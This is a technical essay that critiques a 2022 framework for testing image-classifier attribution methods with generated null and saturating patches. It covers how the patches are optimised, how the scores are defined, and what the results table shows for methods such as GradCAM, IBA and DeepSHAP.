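The score for a penalty also depends on the size of the outputs. If A is 10.0 with $p$ and 10.5 with both patches, the error is half a logit and $\kappa$ is about 0.05. If A is 0.1 on the bare canvas and 0.6 with $q$, the error is the same, but $\kappa$ is almost 1. Direct multiplication therefore gives one of these equal errors 20 times the weight of the other.

A tester could instead treat the conditions as constraints from the start. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for doing this whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, and describe a Lagrangian method in which the weights adapt to the errors. For a null patch, the loss would be

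$$\ell_B(q) + \mu_1\bigl[A(p,q)-A(p)\bigr] + \mu_2\bigl[A(q)-A(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

After each step, the weight $\mu_1$ increases by a small multiple of the current $A(p,q)-A(p)$, or decreases if this difference is negative, and $\mu_2$ changes in the same way. As long as $q$ raises A, $\mu_1$ keeps growing and puts more weight on bringing A down, so the optimiser cannot settle at a compromise like the 2.5 logits above.

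They criticise penalties that add the constrained quantity itself to the loss with a fixed weight. They exempt classical methods that penalise the violation, as the squared terms here do. Their evidence also comes from training networks. In one example, reaching a target sparsity took seven training runs with a fixed weight and one with a constrained method. Generating a patch takes far less computation than training a network, so a tester can do more trial and error. Their argument about accountability still applies, because readers can check a stated level such as "A changes by at most 0.2" but can't tell from a penalty weight of 5 how null the patch is.

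### The canvas

Agarwal (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, notes that the usual replacements for a removed feature often produce unrealistic images. Khakzar and colleagues use a noise canvas but say that their framework does not depend on that choice, because they make the patch null relative to whatever canvas they use. They are right, but a patch that is null on noise may not be null on black, so changing the canvas means generating the patches again.

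Noise has a practical advantage over black because a tester can draw a new noise canvas to find out whether a patch's behaviour depended on the old one, while there is only one black image. There is also some reason to be wary of black. For an insertion test in the thesis, Khakzar started from a blurred image instead because adding pixels to a black one had a stronger adversarial effect, meaning that the network responded to artefacts of the editing.

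A black canvas is convenient for attribution methods whose default baseline is black, because the canvas and baseline already match. With a noise canvas, the tester should pass the canvas to the method as its baseline if the software allows it.

### Keeping the patches away from trivial solutions

Khakzar and colleagues found that optimising the patch's pixels directly tends to get stuck in local solutions that do not meet the conditions. Researchers who generate images to see what a network responds to had run into a related problem, in which the images activate the network but look like high-frequency static. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes the usual remedy as adding a term to the loss that favours smooth images or penalises extreme pixel values. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) adds two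 such terms. One is total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours even areas of colour.

For the patches, Khakzar and colleagues used the deep image prior instead. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, had found that an untrained image-generating network already favours natural-looking pictures, simply because of how its layers are arranged. Such a network $g$ with weights $\theta$ turns a fixed block of noise $z$ into an image. The patch becomes

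$$q = g_\theta(z)$$

and the optimiser adjusts $\theta$ instead of the pixels. All the losses stay the same, with $g_\theta(z)$ in place of $q$. The weights of the classifier under study remain frozen throughout, and the generating network is only a way of describing the patch.

Ulyanov and colleagues tested the effect by fitting their network to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The network fitted the first two much faster. It could eventually reproduce the noise, so the prior makes some images slow to reach rather than impossible. When they used the network to clean up a compressed picture, the result was good after 2,400 steps, but the compression artefacts had returned after 50,000.

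A tester who insists on a very small error will run the optimiser for a long time, and the prior's influence weakens the longer it runs. The patches may then start to resemble the static that the prior was supposed to prevent. They would still be valid because, as Khakzar and colleagues point out, the axioms do not require a patch to look like anything. The deep image prior has an advantage over total variation here because it adds no term to a loss that is already hard to balance. A total-variation term would compete with the conditions, and its weight would also need tuning.

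### Moving the patch

Khakzar and colleagues place the patch in different locations during the optimisation so that the results do not depend on its position. If the patch stays in one place, the optimisation can fit it to the particular noise around it, and its null effect may then depend on a few neighbouring pixels. Khakzar and colleagues also draw on the adversarial patch, a small image optimised to make a classifier output a chosen class wherever someone pastes it.

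Moving the patch makes the task harder, because one set of pixels has to meet the conditions in many places, and the error at any single place will probably be larger. Refuting an axiom takes only one valid image, so a smaller error matters more than robustness, and it is better to keep the patch in one place. Moving the patch is worthwhile when estimating how often a method goes wrong, because the tester then wants results that describe the patch rather than one arrangement of noise.

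### How the number of conditions grows

A null patch among $n$ features must leave the output unchanged in every coalition of the other $n-1$, which gives $2^{n-1}$ equalities. With a second active patch $r$ on the canvas, there are four:

$$A(q)=A(\varnothing),\quad A(p,q)=A(p),\quad A(r,q)=A(r),\quad A(p,r,q)=A(p,r)$$

Ten features require 512 equalities and twenty require 524,288. Checking a finished image with ten features takes only 1,024 runs of the network, but the optimiser has to repeat those runs at every step and reduce hundreds of competing terms together. It could instead use a few randomly chosen coalitions at each step and leave the full check for the end.

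This is also why the tests treat a whole patch as one feature. If each pixel in a 50 by 50 pixel patch had to be null individually, the number of equalities each pixel would have to satisfy would have more than 750 digits.

Khakzar suggests in the thesis that more advanced axioms, such as completeness, would need still more complicated objectives. Completeness doesn't seem to need generated inputs, because two runs of the network give the total that the attributions should add up to for any image.

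### How null is a null patch?

Khakzar and colleagues write that their framework "guarantees that the null feature is not contributing", but squared penalties cannot guarantee this. The claim rests on a stopping rule: after each epoch, they removed patches, checked how much the output changed, and continued until the change was within a threshold, which the paper does not state. The remaining change, as a fraction of the output, averaged 0.0712 over 1,000 samples in the three designs with two patches, and 0.0649 in the design with one.

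An average error of about 7% may be larger than it sounds, because it is a percentage of the output, and the size of a logit means little by itself. Suppose A is 10 with $p$ on the canvas, and adding $q$ changes it by 0.71. If the bare canvas gave 0, then $p$ raised A by 10, and the error is 7% of that. If the bare canvas gave 6, then $p$ raised A by only 4, and the same error is 18% of its effect. Adding 90 to every logit would change no probability, but it would reduce the reported error from 7% to 0.7%.

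It is better to divide by the effect of the active patch. For a null patch, the residual is then

$$r_q = \frac{\max\bigl(|A(p,q)-A(p)|,\; |A(q)-A(\varnothing)|\bigr)}{|A(p)-A(\varnothing)|}$$

$r_q$ doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logits. It also uses the worse result of the two coalitions, so a good result in one can't mask an error in the other. In the design with one patch, the tester divides the unwanted change in B by the intended change in A. This assumes that the logits of A and B are comparable, which is reasonable for two classes of the same classifier. For saturating patches, the residual is the largest difference between any two of $A(p)$, $A(q)$ and $A(p,q)$, divided by the average increase in A from each patch alone.

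A report should give the whole distribution of residuals, or at least the median and the worst case among the images the tester kept. Even when the average residual is small, a few images with large residuals could produce most of the apparent failures.

The tester should take these measurements on the exact image that the attribution methods will receive. An optimiser works with high-precision pixel values and may push some of them outside the range that an image file can hold. Saving the image rounds and clips these values, so a patch that was null before may not be null afterwards. The network's mode can matter too, because many image classifiers contain batch normalisation, which in training mode makes the output for one image depend on the other images processed with it. If the tester measures in training mode but runs the attribution methods in evaluation mode, the measurements apply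 to a different function from the one being explained.

### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance for $r_q$ should depend on the error the test is meant to detect. The exact Shapley value of $q$ is the average of its effects in the two coalitions, so it cannot exceed $r_q$ times the effect of $p$. With a tolerance of 0.02, the correct Shapley score for $q$ is at most 2% of the effect of $p$, so the residual cannot explain why a method gives $q$ 10% of the credit. With a tolerance of 0.1, that 10% might be correct.

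Tightening the tolerance can also show whether the residuals caused a bad result. The tester groups the images by residual and compares the average credit for $q$ across groups. If the credit falls from 12% to 1% as the residual falls from 0.1 to 0.01, it was probably due to imperfections in the patches. If the credit stays at 40% throughout, better patches would not have helped.

A patch that passes in one place should be measured again on fresh noise and in new positions, partly because of the stopping rule. When the patch moves during optimisation, each check uses a random position, and the rule stops at the first pass, which may be due to luck. A new measurement will therefore look worse on average. If $r_q$ rises from 0.02 on the original canvas to 0.4 on others, the null effect was specific to that combination of patch and noise. The original image is still a valid test case because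 its own four outputs meet the conditions, but the tester cannot treat the patch as null elsewhere.

### Discarding failures

Some images will miss the tolerance, and discarding them changes the sample. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds. A patch that raises "husky" will tend to raise "malamute" too, and the optimiser may find no way to separate them, while "husky" and "teapot" should be easy to separate. If a tester draws 1,000 pairs of classes and discards the 300 that fail, the rest will contain too few pairs of similar classes. Class sensitivity is hardest for those pairs, so a method's average score will be too high.

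Several precautions help:

- Fix the tolerance, the maximum number of steps and the number of attempts before running any attribution method.
- After a failure, try the same pair of classes again with new noise instead of drawing an easier pair.
- Use the same surviving images for every method.
- Publish the number of failures and the pairs that never succeeded.

The tester must decide which images to keep without looking at the heatmaps. Otherwise, the tester could easily assume that an image is faulty because every method fails on it, and so discard evidence against the methods.

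This lets readers see which pairs are missing, so the claim can be limited to classes the optimiser could separate. It does not make the surviving pairs representative of all pairs.

### Null for the logit, but not for the probability

A patch can be perfectly null for one form of the output and have a large effect on the other. Take a classifier with 1,000 classes, and suppose that the active patch $p$ raises the logit of class $a$ to 10 while all the others are 0. The probability of $a$ is

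$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+999} \approx 0.96$$

Now add a patch $q$ that raises the logit of class $b$ to 10 and changes no other logit. The logit of $a$ is still 10, so $q$ is null for it. But the probability of $a$ falls to

$$\frac{e^{10}}{2e^{10}+998} \approx 0.49$$

An attribution method that explains the probability should give $q$ a substantial negative score. With the two patches as features and a canvas on which all logits are 0, the exact Shapley values for the probability are 0.72 for $p$ and $-0.23$ for $q$. If the heatmap shows absolute values, the "null" patch $q$ correctly receives about a quarter of the credit.

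Gradients are affected even more. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how a probability $P_c$ responds to a logit $S_i$:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_i} = P_c(\delta_{ic} - P_i)$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. With both patches present, the probability of $a$ has a derivative of 0.25 with respect to its own logit and $-0.24$ with respect to the logit of $b$. The pixels of both patches would light up about equally in a map of absolute gradients, if the two logits are equally sensitive to their pixels, and the map would be right.

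A patch can also be null for every probability but not for the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lerma and Lucas show. If a patch raises all 1,000 logits by 5, a method that explains the logit should give it a score of 5.

Saturation is also affected, because probabilities level off near 1 even when the logit keeps rising. If each of two patches alone raises the logit of $a$ to 15 and together they raise it to 30, the probability is 0.9997 with one patch and almost exactly 1 with both. The patches look saturated in the probability, even though their effects on the logit add up.

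Software can easily introduce this mismatch. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, describes GradCAM as typically using the logit, while Lerma and Lucas report implementations that use the probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that it is generally unclear which of the two an attribution method explains, and finds that the choice changes its results. Methods related to GradCAM tended to do better when explaining probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. The appendix to the paper by Khakzar and colleagues applies softmax to the network's output, which implies that the conditions were on logits, so attributions should be computed for logits too.

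Fixing B at a moderate level also reduces the damage. If $q$ raises the logit of $b$ only to 5, the probability of $a$ falls from 0.957 to 0.951, and the patch is nearly null for both quantities. If an optimiser maximised B until its logit reached 20, the probability of $a$ would drop below 0.0001. But a weaker patch is a less demanding test, because the network responds to it less and a faulty method is less likely to be misled.

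### A positive control

Before trusting a low score for an attribution method, the tester should run the same test on a method known to merit a high score. The exact Shapley value, with the two patches as the only players, can serve as this positive control. Computing it requires only the four outputs from step 7.

Suppose these outputs are $A(\varnothing)=0.5$, $A(p)=10.5$, $A(q)=0.7$ and $A(p,q)=10.6$. The Shapley values are then

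$$\phi_p = \tfrac{1}{2}(10.0 + 9.9) = 9.95, \qquad \phi_q = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15$$

The null patch $q$ gets 0.15, or 1.5% of the total of 10.1, and $p$ gets the other 9.95. The tester makes a heatmap by spreading each value evenly over the pixels of its patch and setting all other pixels to zero, then passes the heatmap to the program that scores the attribution methods.

If the program gives the null patch 40% of the credit, something is wrong with the test. The code may have swapped patch positions or loaded the wrong class. Passing the control does not show that the Shapley value is the best definition of contribution. The Shapley value passes almost by construction, because the tester has kept only images on which $q$ makes little difference, and $q$'s score is calculated from those same differences.

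The control cannot replace the residual either. If $q$ raises A by 3 logits on the bare canvas and lowers it by 3 when $p$ is present, the Shapley value of $q$ is zero even though $q$ is not null. The residual detects this because it is computed separately for each coalition.

For the other designs, the same calculation lets us use a measured answer instead of an assumed one. Suppose two patches $p$ and $q$, meant to saturate, give $A(p)=10.4$, $A(q)=10.1$ and $A(p,q)=10.6$ on a canvas with $A(\varnothing)=0.5$. Their Shapley values are 5.2 and 4.9, so a method that approximates Shapley values should attribute slightly more to $p$ than to $q$.

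## Scoring the methods, and the results of the 2022 experiments

To compare attribution methods, the tester must reduce each map to a score for how well it matches the measured effects of the patches. Khakzar and colleagues defined one score for each of their four designs and compared nine attribution methods. The results clearly separate a few methods from the rest, but they need careful interpretation because a wrong map can do well, or a right one badly, on some of the scores.

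### The four scores

The attribution of pixel $i$ when the method explains output A is $S_A(i)$, and the sum of these attributions over all pixels in patch $p$ is $S_A(p)$.

For the null patch $q$, the paper describes the score as the credit given to $q$ relative to all the credit given:

$$\text{null score} = \frac{S_A(q)}{\sum_i S_A(i)}$$

If a map gives 6 to the active patch, 3 to the null patch and 1 to the background, the score is 0.3, and lower is better. The formula as printed has the active patch in the numerator, which would give 0.6 here and make higher scores better. This is probably an error, because the paper treats low scores as good, and the methods with the lowest scores are the ones whose example heatmaps avoid the null patch.

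For two patches and two outputs, the score measures how far the maps for A and B overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i \in p \cup q} \min\bigl(S_A(i),\, S_B(i)\bigr)}{S_A(p) + S_B(q)}$$

Suppose the map for A gives 8 to $p$ and 2 to $q$, while the map for B gives 1 to $p$ and 9 to $q$, with each value spread evenly over its patch. The smaller values add up to $1 + 2 = 3$, the denominator is $8 + 9 = 17$, and the score is 0.18. Scores range from 0 for maps that share nothing to 1 for identical maps. A method that gets the patches the wrong way round also scores 1, as it should.

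A tester should rescale the two maps to the same total before computing the score. Otherwise, if the map for A gives 5 to each patch and the map for B gives 50 to each, the score is $10/55$, again 0.18, although the method has not distinguished the outputs.

With one patch and two outputs, the score is a correlation across many images. For each image, the tester divides the average attribution inside the patch by the average outside it, once for each output:

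$$R_A = \frac{\text{average of } S_A \text{ inside } p}{\text{average of } S_A \text{ outside } p}, \qquad \text{score} = \text{corr}(R_A, R_B)$$

The patch raises A and leaves B unchanged, so a good method should make $R_A$ large and keep $R_B$ close to 1. Take three images with $R_A$ equal to 4, 6 and 8. If $R_B$ is also 4, 6 and 8, the method marks the patch regardless of the output, and the score is 1. If $R_B$ is 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, the patch gets about as much attribution for B as the background does, and the score is 0.

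The saturation score is also a correlation across images, this time between the credit for the two patches:

$$\text{saturation score} = \text{corr}\bigl(S_A(p),\, S_A(q)\bigr)$$

Higher scores are better. A method that gives both patches 3 in one image, 5 in the next and 7 in the third scores 1. A method that gives 10 to one patch and 0 to the other, swapping the two values from image to image, scores $-1$.

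### What the experiment found

Khakzar and colleagues used a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on ImageNet. For the null-patch test they generated 1,000 images, each for a randomly chosen output, and averaged the scores. The table lists the methods from the lowest null score to the highest.

| Method | Null patch (lower is better) | One patch, two outputs (lower is better) | Two patches, two outputs (lower is better) | Saturation (higher is better) |
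|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 | 0.469 | −0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.931 | −0.130 |
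| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

Extremal perturbation, GradCAM and IBA do best on the null patch. Lower scores are better, and the next method, GradCAM++, scores more than twice as high as IBA. The same three also do best on two patches with two outputs. The paper reports average scores but not how much they vary between images, and the patches were not perfectly null, so the order among the top three means little, though the gap between them and the gradient is large.

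DeepSHAP comes last on the null patch, although it is designed to approximate the Shapley value, which gives a null player exactly zero. Khakzar and colleagues attribute this to its backward pass, because the other methods that send a signal back to the pixels also do badly. For FullGrad, they suspect the gradients in the early layers. They attribute GradCAM's small remaining error to its coarse map. This makes sense, because stretching a map with so few cells will spread some credit across the edge of a patch. These are plausible guesses, but they did not test them separately.

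### Why DeepSHAP can score more than 1

DeepSHAP averages 1.03, but a share of a non-negative total cannot be greater than 1. FullGrad's score of 1.00 is almost as odd, because if it were a share, it would mean that FullGrad gave all the attribution to the null patch and none to the patch that raised the output.

Negative attributions could produce such a number. If a map gives 5.15 to the null patch, 2 to the active patch and $-2.15$ to the background, the total is 5 and the null patch's "share" is 1.03. Totals close to zero distort the average even more. An image with 5 on the null patch and a total of 0.1 has a share of 50, and one such image among 1,000 raises the average by 0.05.

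A different denominator would also do it. Suppose the score was really the credit for the null patch divided by the credit for the active patch:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{S_A(q)}{S_A(p)}$$

A score of 1 would then mean equal credit for both patches, and the score could exceed 1. The paper also uses background attributions "only for scaling", so the code may have adjusted both patches for the background before comparing them. With attributions of 3.06 per pixel on the null patch, 3 on the active patch and 1 on the background, subtracting the background gives a score of $2.06/2 = 1.03$.

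The ratio fits the other results much better than the share does. Read as a ratio, the plain gradient's 0.835 means that it gave the null patch slightly less attribution than the active one. Read as a share, it would mean at least five times as much, and there is no obvious reason why a gradient would give more to a patch that does nothing. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the worst methods "identify all features within the input as important", which describes a ratio near 1. FullGrad also produces nearly the same map for both outputs in the two-patch test, where its overlap is 0.931. A method whose map barely changes with the output should give the two patches about equal attribution, for a ratio of about 1.

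Even an average ratio of 1.03 is unsurprising for a method with no overall preference. If the method favours the active patch in half the images, with a ratio of 0.8, and the null patch in the other half, with a ratio of 1.25, the average is 1.025.

If the scores are ratios of non-negative numbers, a ratio of $r$ means that the null patch gets $r/(1+r)$ of the credit given to the two patches. Applying this formula to an average ratio gives an upper limit on the average share, because a few large ratios raise the average ratio more than they raise the average share. On average, extremal perturbation then gives the null patch at most 4.5% of the credit, GradCAM 12%, integrated gradients 35%, the gradient 46% and DeepSHAP 51%. DeepSHAP still fails, but by not distinguishing between the patches rather than by crediting only the wrong one.

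This is an inference from the pattern of the numbers. The paper names a code repository that could settle which formula produced the results. The paper also does not state the baseline for integrated gradients. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues, 2021) used a baseline of zero and 50 steps. If the 2022 experiments did the same, integrated gradients measured contributions against a uniform image while the test measured them against noise, and the method's score of 0.534 may partly reflect that mismatch.

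### Choosing a better null score

Whatever the code did, a share of the whole image is a poor score for this test, because a method can lower it just by putting attribution on the background. If each patch covers 5% of the image, a useless method that gives every pixel the same attribution puts 5% of the total on the null patch. It scores 0.05, almost as good as extremal perturbation's 0.047.

Comparing only the patches avoids this problem:

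$$\frac{S_A(q)}{S_A(p) + S_A(q)}$$

The useless method now scores 0.5. The score stays between 0 and 1 as long as neither sum is negative. The tester should report the background's share separately, since a method that puts 90% of its credit on plain noise has a problem this score will not show.

The tester must also decide how to handle signs. A patch can be null as a whole while some of its pixels raise the output and others lower it by the same amount. If a method gives $+3$ to half of the patch and $-3$ to the other half, the total is correctly zero, but taking absolute values first would give the null patch a score of 6. For methods that satisfy completeness, it is therefore better to sum the signed values within each patch. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) compared 23 attribution methods with a modified deletion test and found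 that raw attribution values did better than earlier work had suggested, which is another reason to score a method's output before processing it. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, return values whose sum has no clear meaning, and for these the tester may want to report both signed and absolute scores.

### Noise can look like class sensitivity

The overlap score takes the minimum pixel by pixel, so it rewards noisy maps. A method that ignores the choice of output should score 1. But suppose such a method returns fresh random noise each time, with each pixel's attribution being the absolute value of a draw from a standard normal distribution. The average attribution is then 0.80, while the average of the smaller of two such attributions is only 0.47, so the method scores $0.47/0.80 \approx 0.59$.

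The gradient scored 0.469, DeepSHAP 0.507 and guided backpropagation 0.555. These methods usually produce grainy maps, so part of the apparent difference between the two outputs may be noise that falls on different pixels. Khakzar and colleagues say that these methods "slightly switch" between the patches, which may overstate the effect. GradCAM++ also scored 0.469, but its maps are smooth, so noise is a less likely explanation for its score.

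In the appendix to the thesis, Khakzar criticises an earlier test for this problem. That test used the correlation between the maps for different classes, and the gradient counted as class-sensitive even though its maps differed only by "a mere shift in noise". Khakzar writes that the newer framework avoids this, but only the one-patch score does, because it averages over the whole patch. The overlap score does not. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) describes a similar bias towards noisy gradient maps in another popular test, which replaces the network's weights with random values and checks whether the map changes.

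Adding up the attributions within each patch before taking the minimum removes most of the noise. The random method above then scores close to 1, and the example with 8, 2, 1 and 9 still gives 0.18.

### Correlations ignore the amount of credit

A correlation shows whether two quantities rise and fall together across images, but the designs are about how much credit each patch gets. The one-patch score can therefore go wrong in both directions. Take the three images with $R_A$ equal to 4, 6 and 8 again:

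| $R_B$ in the three images | What the method does when explaining B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | Gives the patch less than the background, which is roughly right | 1 (worst) |
| 6, 9, 6 | Gives the patch far more than the background, which is wrong | 0 (apparently ideal) |

GradCAM's 0.050 is weak evidence on its own, but the paper's example heatmaps support it. In them, GradCAM's map stops marking the patch when the output changes from A to B.

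This score is undefined for the exact Shapley value, which should serve as a positive control. With the patches as the only players, the background gets zero attribution, so both $R_A$ and $R_B$ involve dividing by zero. For methods whose attributions are in logits, the tester can use $|S_B(p)|/|S_A(p)|$ instead. If the patch adds 10 logits to A and 0.1 to B, the Shapley value scores 0.01.

The saturation score is worse, because it is a correlation and doesn't measure whether two saturating patches get equal credit. Suppose a method divides 10 logits between two such patches, $p$ and $q$, giving them 5.2 and 4.8 in one image, 4.9 and 5.1 in the next, and 5 and 5 in the third. The credit is almost equal, but the correlation is $-1$ because $q$ gets less whenever $p$ gets more. A method that always gives $p$ twice as much as $q$ (2 and 1, 4 and 2, 6 and 3) scores a perfect 1.

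Fixing the total credit lowers the saturation score, while making whole maps brighter in some images than in others raises it. Extremal perturbation uses a mask of fixed area, so marking more of one patch leaves less area for the other. This could produce its score of $-0.680$ even if the mask often covered part of both patches, although the paper's example heatmaps do show it favouring one. GradCAM++ scored $-0.571$, well below IBA's $-0.223$, yet Khakzar and colleagues discuss one-sided credit only for extremal perturbation and IBA. The score alone doesn't show whether GradCAM++ credited one patch or divided a roughly fixed total almost equally between the two.

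Dividing the smaller patch's credit by the larger one's would answer the question directly. The nearly equal method above would score 0.92, 0.96 and 1 on its three images, and the two-to-one method would score 0.5 on each. A method that marked only one patch would score 0.

### Reading the tests together

Guided backpropagation has by far the best saturation score, 0.703. But it also scores 0.704 on the null patch and 0.979 on one patch with two outputs, so it marks patches whether or not they affect the output. The credit it gives two saturating patches is therefore not evidence that it detected their equal effects, as Khakzar and colleagues warn.

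Extremal perturbation's results are harder to explain. It has the best scores in the table for the null patch and for two patches with two outputs, but it scores 0.759 when there is only one patch. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that removal-based methods may settle on the only predictive feature in the image, even if it is predictive for another class. A simpler explanation might be that extremal perturbation has to place its mask somewhere, even when nothing in the image supports the output. With two patches on the canvas, there is a good location for B's mask. With only $p$, every location is about equally useless, and a slight effect of the patch on B could be enough to attract the mask. A user would have the same problem when asking why a network gave some support to "cat" for a photograph containing only a dog, because the method would still highlight a region as if it were clear evidence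 for "cat".

The paper's conclusion omits this. It lists GradCAM, IBA and extremal perturbation as the only methods that are class-sensitive and do not credit null patches. A paragraph just before the conclusion adds the qualification that "when only one feature is present, only CAM prevails". The paper is also not quite consistent about IBA, which scores 0.295, far better than most methods. The table's caption lists IBA as a partial exception, but the discussion groups it with extremal perturbation as marking the same patch for both outputs.

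Two pairs of identical scores in the table are also worth checking against the code, since they could be due to chance or copying errors. Integrated gradients and extremal perturbation have the same one-patch score, 0.759, and the gradient and GradCAM++ have the same two-patch score, 0.469. The example heatmaps for extremal perturbation are consistent with its score, since they mark the patch for both outputs.

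GradCAM is the only method without a bad result. Its saturation score of 0.243 is modest, but that score is the least informative of the four. Integrated gradients does moderately well with two patches and poorly with one, though noise and the unknown baseline make both results harder to interpret. FullGrad fails most clearly, because it produces almost the same map for either output, with either one patch or two.

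### Applying the methods to earlier layers

Khakzar and colleagues also applied IBA and GradCAM++ to earlier layers of the ResNet, which give sharper maps. They repeated three of the tests on four layers, with layer 4 the deepest. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Method and test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++, null patch | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
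| GradCAM++, two patches | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| GradCAM++, one patch | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |
| IBA, null patch | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| IBA, two patches | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| IBA, one patch | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |

GradCAM++ performs worse at layers before the last. At layer 1 its maps for the two outputs are almost identical, so a user who chose that layer for a sharper picture would learn little about the chosen class. IBA's scores don't support the paper's conclusion that both methods comply with the axioms only at the final layer. Its null score is slightly better at layer 3 than at layer 4, and its one-patch score is worst at layer 4. GradCAM++ doesn't clearly comply at any layer, since it still scores 0.453 at the last one.

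These results complicate the main comparison. GradCAM got its good scores on the deepest grids, while the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP were computed back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that comparing methods at different layers is unfair for this reason, and propose evaluating them at the same layers. But depth cannot explain the whole difference, because GradCAM and GradCAM++ both use the last layer and differ mainly in their weights, yet their null scores are 0.135 and 0.452. IBA at layer 1 also does better, at 0.315, than GradCAM++ at layer 4. Running GradCAM on the earlier layers, or integrated gradients on the activations of layer 4, would show how much of the gap comes from the layer, but Khakzar and colleagues report neither.

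### Agreement with other tests

Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues had tested six of the nine methods on ImageNet photographs a year earlier. In their insertion test, which adds the top-ranked pixels first, higher scores are better. IBA scored 0.713, GradCAM 0.703 and extremal perturbation 0.676, ahead of guided backpropagation at 0.529, DeepSHAP at 0.430 and integrated gradients at 0.358. The top three are the same as in the null-patch test, but integrated gradients falls from fourth of the six to last.

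The deletion results agree less well. Lower scores are better, and guided backpropagation (0.132), GradCAM (0.133) and extremal perturbation (0.135) are practically tied, with only IBA clearly ahead at 0.090. Deletion therefore barely distinguishes guided backpropagation from GradCAM, while the generated patches separated them sharply. Khakzar writes in the thesis appendix that guided backpropagation and integrated gradients scored well in an older removal test despite marking null patches. But integrated gradients came last on both insertion and deletion in the 2021 results, so the details of a removal test evidently matter a great deal.

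No published study seems to have repeated the 2022 experiments or reused their generated images. Rao and colleagues designed their own tests instead, as did Hesse and colleagues. The scores in the table therefore come from one research group and one implementation, and nobody appears to have checked whether another network, canvas or set of patches would give the same ranking.

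## What a failed null-patch test does and does not show

In the 2022 experiments, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients, which Khakzar and colleagues describe as "theoretically axiomatic methods", gave much of the credit to null patches. That result alone doesn't show that either method broke an axiom. Even a correct computation of integrated gradients, or of each pixel's Shapley value, can give credit to a completely null patch.

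### A null patch is not a null variable

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, call Sensitivity(b) the "functional null" axiom because it concerns features the function never depends on. The network still depends on the pixels of a null patch $q$. The optimiser has only kept A the same when they all change together from canvas to patch values, and only in two coalitions. Sensitivity(b) therefore does not apply to $q$, and a method can give $q$ credit without violating it.

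Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define three degrees of irrelevance to a function. A feature is globally null if the function never depends on it, locally null at an input if the function does not depend on it anywhere near that input, and pointwise null at an input if the function's derivative with respect to the feature is zero there. A globally null feature is also locally null at every input, and a feature that is locally null at an input is also pointwise null there.

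A null patch need not meet even the weakest of these conditions. For example, a patch might change a single pixel from its canvas value of 0 to 1, where the network's output is $f(x) = x(1-x)$. The output is 0 with or without the patch, but its derivative at $x=1$ is $-1$. If a gradient map marks this pixel, it correctly shows that small changes to the pixel's value affect the output.

Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against one another only if they target the same notion of irrelevance. By that standard, the 2022 comparison is questionable, since it ranks the gradient alongside extremal perturbation, which looks for a region to preserve.

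Gevaert and Saeys propose a requirement that fits a null patch better, called feature-level consistency. If removing a feature the way the method itself does never changes the output, whichever other features are absent, the method should give that feature zero attribution. They consider this a minimal requirement for removal-based methods. It clearly applies to a method that removes whole patches by restoring the canvas. But integrated gradients changes all the pixels gradually, and DeepSHAP treats every pixel as a separate feature, so neither removes features in the way that makes $q$ null.

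### Credit from the path

The earlier counterexample for integrated gradients gave a null feature a score of $-\tfrac{1}{6}$, which may look too small to matter. A constant $k$ makes it as large as we like:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + k\,x_1 x_2 (1 - x_2)$$

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of two patches, where 0 is the canvas and 1 is the full patch. With the baseline at $(0,0)$ and the input at $(1,1)$, as before, $k$ has no effect on the four outputs that the tester measures, so patch 2 is null with a residual of exactly zero. Integrated gradients follows the line on which both strengths equal $t$:

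$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \bigl[1 + k\,t(1-t)\bigr]\,dt = 1 + \tfrac{k}{6}, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 k\,t(1-2t)\,dt = -\tfrac{k}{6}$$

With $k=3$, integrated gradients gives patch 1 a credit of 1.5 and the null patch $-0.5$. With $k=30$, it gives them 6 and $-5$. The four outputs are the same in both cases, so they don't limit how much credit the method can correctly give a null patch.

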